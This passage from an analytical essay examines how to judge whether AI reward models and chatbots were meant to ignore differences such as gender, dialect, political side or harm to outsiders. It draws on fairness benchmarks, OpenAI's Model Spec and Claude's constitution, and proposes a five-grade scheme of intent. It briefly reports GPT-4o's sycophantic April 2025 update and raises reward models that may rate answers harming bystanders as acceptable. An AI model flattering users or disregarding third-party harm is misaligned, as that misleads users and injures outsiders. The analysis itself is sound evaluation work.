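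Bell and Wang conclude that favouring one standard over another is a value-laden decision for which researchers are scientifically and morally accountable. Their evidence comes from published work, which may not reflect how researchers made decisions in the laboratory, and most of their examples concern image and text classifiers. But researchers who treat length, formatting or a confident tone as spurious in reward models have to make the same decision.

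### When equal treatment is wrong

A developer can also ask for too much invariance. If a man and a woman with no symptoms ask whether they should sign up for routine mammograms, the same answer would be wrong for one of them. Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) built a multiple-choice benchmark, Difference Awareness, around such cases. Demir and colleagues describe it as testing whether a model can distinguish questions that call for equal treatment from questions where a difference between groups justifies different answers.

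Suppose a test has 80 questions whose answers should be the same regardless of gender and 20 whose answers should differ by gender. A model that ignores gender completely gets the first 80 right and the other 20 wrong, so it scores 80%. It would score 100% on a test with only the first 80 questions. Most of the demographic tests described earlier include only questions that call for equal treatment.

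Someone has to decide which questions belong in which group, and what to assume when the answer is unclear. The labelling policy for Demir and colleagues' prompt pairs treated positively framed requests as invariant by default. Labellers could mark a pair dependent only if they cited the specific content that should differ. This default is reasonable for cooking instructions but could be risky for medical questions, because a labeller who doesn't know about a relevant difference between men and women cannot cite it.

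OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) instead compared a chatbot's responses to users with different names, using a language model to judge whether the differences reflected harmful stereotypes. Demir and colleagues object that the study applied this same test to every task, without specifying where a demographic difference would be warranted. The study is therefore evidence about stereotyping, which OpenAI clearly wants to avoid, but it can't show whether the chatbot adapts its answers when it should.

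### What OpenAI and Anthropic declare

Both companies publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out "the intended behavior for the models that power OpenAI's products". One of its goals is to prevent those models from causing serious harm "to users or others", which explicitly includes people outside the conversation. The blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including "Uphold fairness" and "Assume an objective point of view".

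These intentions change over time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The December revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17. For example, the chatbot should refuse immersive violent role play with them. The August revision clarified which kinds of chatbot relationships are appropriate for teenagers and how the chatbot should handle false premises.

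The principles for teenagers call for sensitivity to the user's age. A paired test that changed only the age from 35 to 15 should find a difference in some conversations, and an unchanged answer could be a failure. An auditor would also need the version of the principles that applied to the model being tested. A chatbot that joined in violent role play with a 15-year-old as readily as with an adult would contradict the principles of December 2025, but we couldn't use those principles as evidence of what OpenAI intended for a model released a year earlier.

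In January 2026, Anthropic published its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe the company's intentions for its chatbot, Claude, and acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match them. They want Claude to be even-handed on political subjects by default. It should use neutral terms, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and generally not volunteer political opinions.

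This invariance is limited. Claude should also be factually accurate, so its answers to two political camps may differ where the evidence favours one of them. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can also change the default within limits. A political party could presumably build a campaign assistant that argues only for its own policies, and a paired test of that assistant would show little about what Anthropic intended for Claude in general. OpenAI's rule on objectivity is also a default. thezvi lists it as a "user-level" rule, and developers rank above users in the order of authority that OpenAI published in September 2025.

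Much of the constitution is also too general to determine what Claude should do in a particular conversation. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, observes that many parts consist of broad principles, though the document also has concrete examples and rankings of priorities. A person or a model still has to judge which of two answers is more "even-handed". Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to create synthetic data and to rank responses. If a language model does the ranking, its output determines how the principles people wrote apply in each case.

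### Comparing declarations with tests

Anthropic and OpenAI have tested political even-handedness more publicly than any other invariance they have declared. In late 2025, each published a test that compares a chatbot's answers to political requests written from opposing sides. Fortune (2025) reported in November on Anthropic's efforts to train Claude to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. The Trump administration was then stepping up a campaign against what it calls "woke AI". Under US federal rules, the language models that agencies buy are supposed to be ideologically neutral.

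Anthropic's motive, whether principle, commerce or political pressure, doesn't affect whether the invariance was intended. If a company states a goal, the result is intended even if the company stated it to win government contracts. The motive may matter later, if the government's idea of neutrality changes and the company changes its tests to match.

A test of this kind can pair a request to argue for a carbon tax with a request to argue against one, and compare how thorough the two answers are. A chatbot could pass by refusing both, so the test also has to count refusals. Equal depth is harder to apply as a standard when one side has much better evidence. For example, equally thorough arguments that vaccines do and don't cause autism would conflict with the aim of accuracy. The people who pick the topics therefore decide where the invariance should hold.

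Both tests examine the finished chatbot, which can be even-handed when the reward model is not. Suppose a reward model scores answers from one political side 0.1 higher, and a later stage of training cancels the effect. The chatbot would pass both tests, and nobody outside the company would know about the reward model's bias until someone reused the model without that later stage.

Revising a policy can also change a model's measured adherence to it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that its models followed the Spec significantly better on a set of difficult prompts than the company's best system had the previous May. OpenAI believes most of the gain came from better training, but says changes to the policy may explain some of it. If a chatbot breaks the rules on 30 of 100 prompts, and a revision makes 10 of those answers acceptable, its adherence rises from 70% to 80% even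 though the chatbot hasn't changed. Grading the earlier and later models against the same version of the Spec would separate the two effects.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives fairness as one reason for making the rules public, since people need to understand how AI is treating them and be able to question it. Publishing the rules helps, but a user normally sees only the answer to their own question. Someone who writes in Scots can't tell from that whether the same question in standard English would have got a better answer, so they also need a published test.

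### Grading the evidence of intention

These comparisons suggest five grades for an invariance, according to the evidence that someone intended it:

- Declared and tested: someone responsible for the model stated it as a goal, and a test checked for it.
- Declared but untested: the statement exists but the test does not.
- Delegated to a labelling model: people asked a language model to decide what should count, and it produced the invariance.
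- By-product: it came from the data, the base model or the training method, and nobody stated it as a goal.
- Contrary to a declared aim: the model ignores something that its developer said should matter.

The statement must come from someone responsible for the model in question, and from before its release. That rules out the list of "spoiler" features in *SEAL*, which outside researchers drew up. A developer's later explanation is weaker evidence too, since it may reflect what the developer learned from the failure. Some of the invariances in the table are only aims, which the model may not have achieved:

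| Difference that the model ignores, or should ignore | Model | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Reward model trained with a paraphrase penalty by Wu and colleagues | Declared and tested |
| Political side of a request | Claude and ChatGPT | Declared and tested, in the chatbots |
| Whether the user hopes for flattery | GPT-4o after the update of April 2025 | Declared but untested at release |
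| Attributes that Gemini did not list as causes of quality | Crome's reward models | Delegated to a labelling model |
| Whether one prompt gets worse answers than another | Reward models that learn only from comparisons within a prompt | By-product |
| Whether a reply matches the user's dialect | The 17 reward models tested by Mire and colleagues | No verdict |
| Harm to people outside the conversation | The reward models behind ChatGPT and Claude | Contrary to a declared aim if present, but no verdict on whether it is |

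"Declared and tested" rates the evidence that an invariance was intended, so a model can receive this grade even if it fails the test. For example, the reward model trained with the paraphrase penalty still lost some accuracy when researchers altered its inputs.

The GPT-4o case shows how quickly a grade can change. In its guidelines against sycophancy, OpenAI had in effect declared that an answer should not depend on what the user hopes to hear, but it had no launch test for this. Once users had the update, its behaviour plainly contradicted that aim. If OpenAI had kept the update, it could no longer have called the flattery an accident.

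Crome relied on Gemini to list what affects quality. A language model also applied the labels that Demir and colleagues used, but it followed a policy that people had written. A critic can dispute that policy directly, but would have to read a large sample of Gemini's lists and work out what they have in common before disputing them.

Reward models' insensitivity to differences between prompts is an unintended result of how annotators compare answers. But the problem is well known, so a company that used the scores to check whether Scots speakers get worse advice would be responsible for the misleading result. The leanings that reward models inherit from Llama and Gemma are also unintended, at least until a developer learns of them and chooses a base model because of them.

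The dialect scores suggest a pattern, but they don't show whether any developer chose it. A developer might have wanted a reward model that gives almost no bonus for matching the user's dialect, since some users may prefer replies in standard English, or might never have thought about it. Each developer's instructions to annotators could settle the question, and the answer might well differ among the 17. A general commitment to fairness would not settle it, because people who favour fairness disagree about whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect.

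Harm to outsiders is the case with the clearest declared aim, but it is also the hardest to test. OpenAI includes other people in its goal of preventing serious harm, and Askell and colleagues list caring about the interests of everyone with a stake among the ideals behind the constitution. A reward model that scored the ditch answer and the waste-site answer equally would fall short of both. But outside researchers cannot run paired tests on reward models that the companies keep private. Testing the chatbots instead would not be enough, because a chatbot that recommends the waste site may have learned to do so at another stage of training. To show whether the reward models meet these aims, the companies would have to publish tests of the models themselves, using pairs that differ only in who gets hurt and a threshold, set in advance, for how large a score gap counts.
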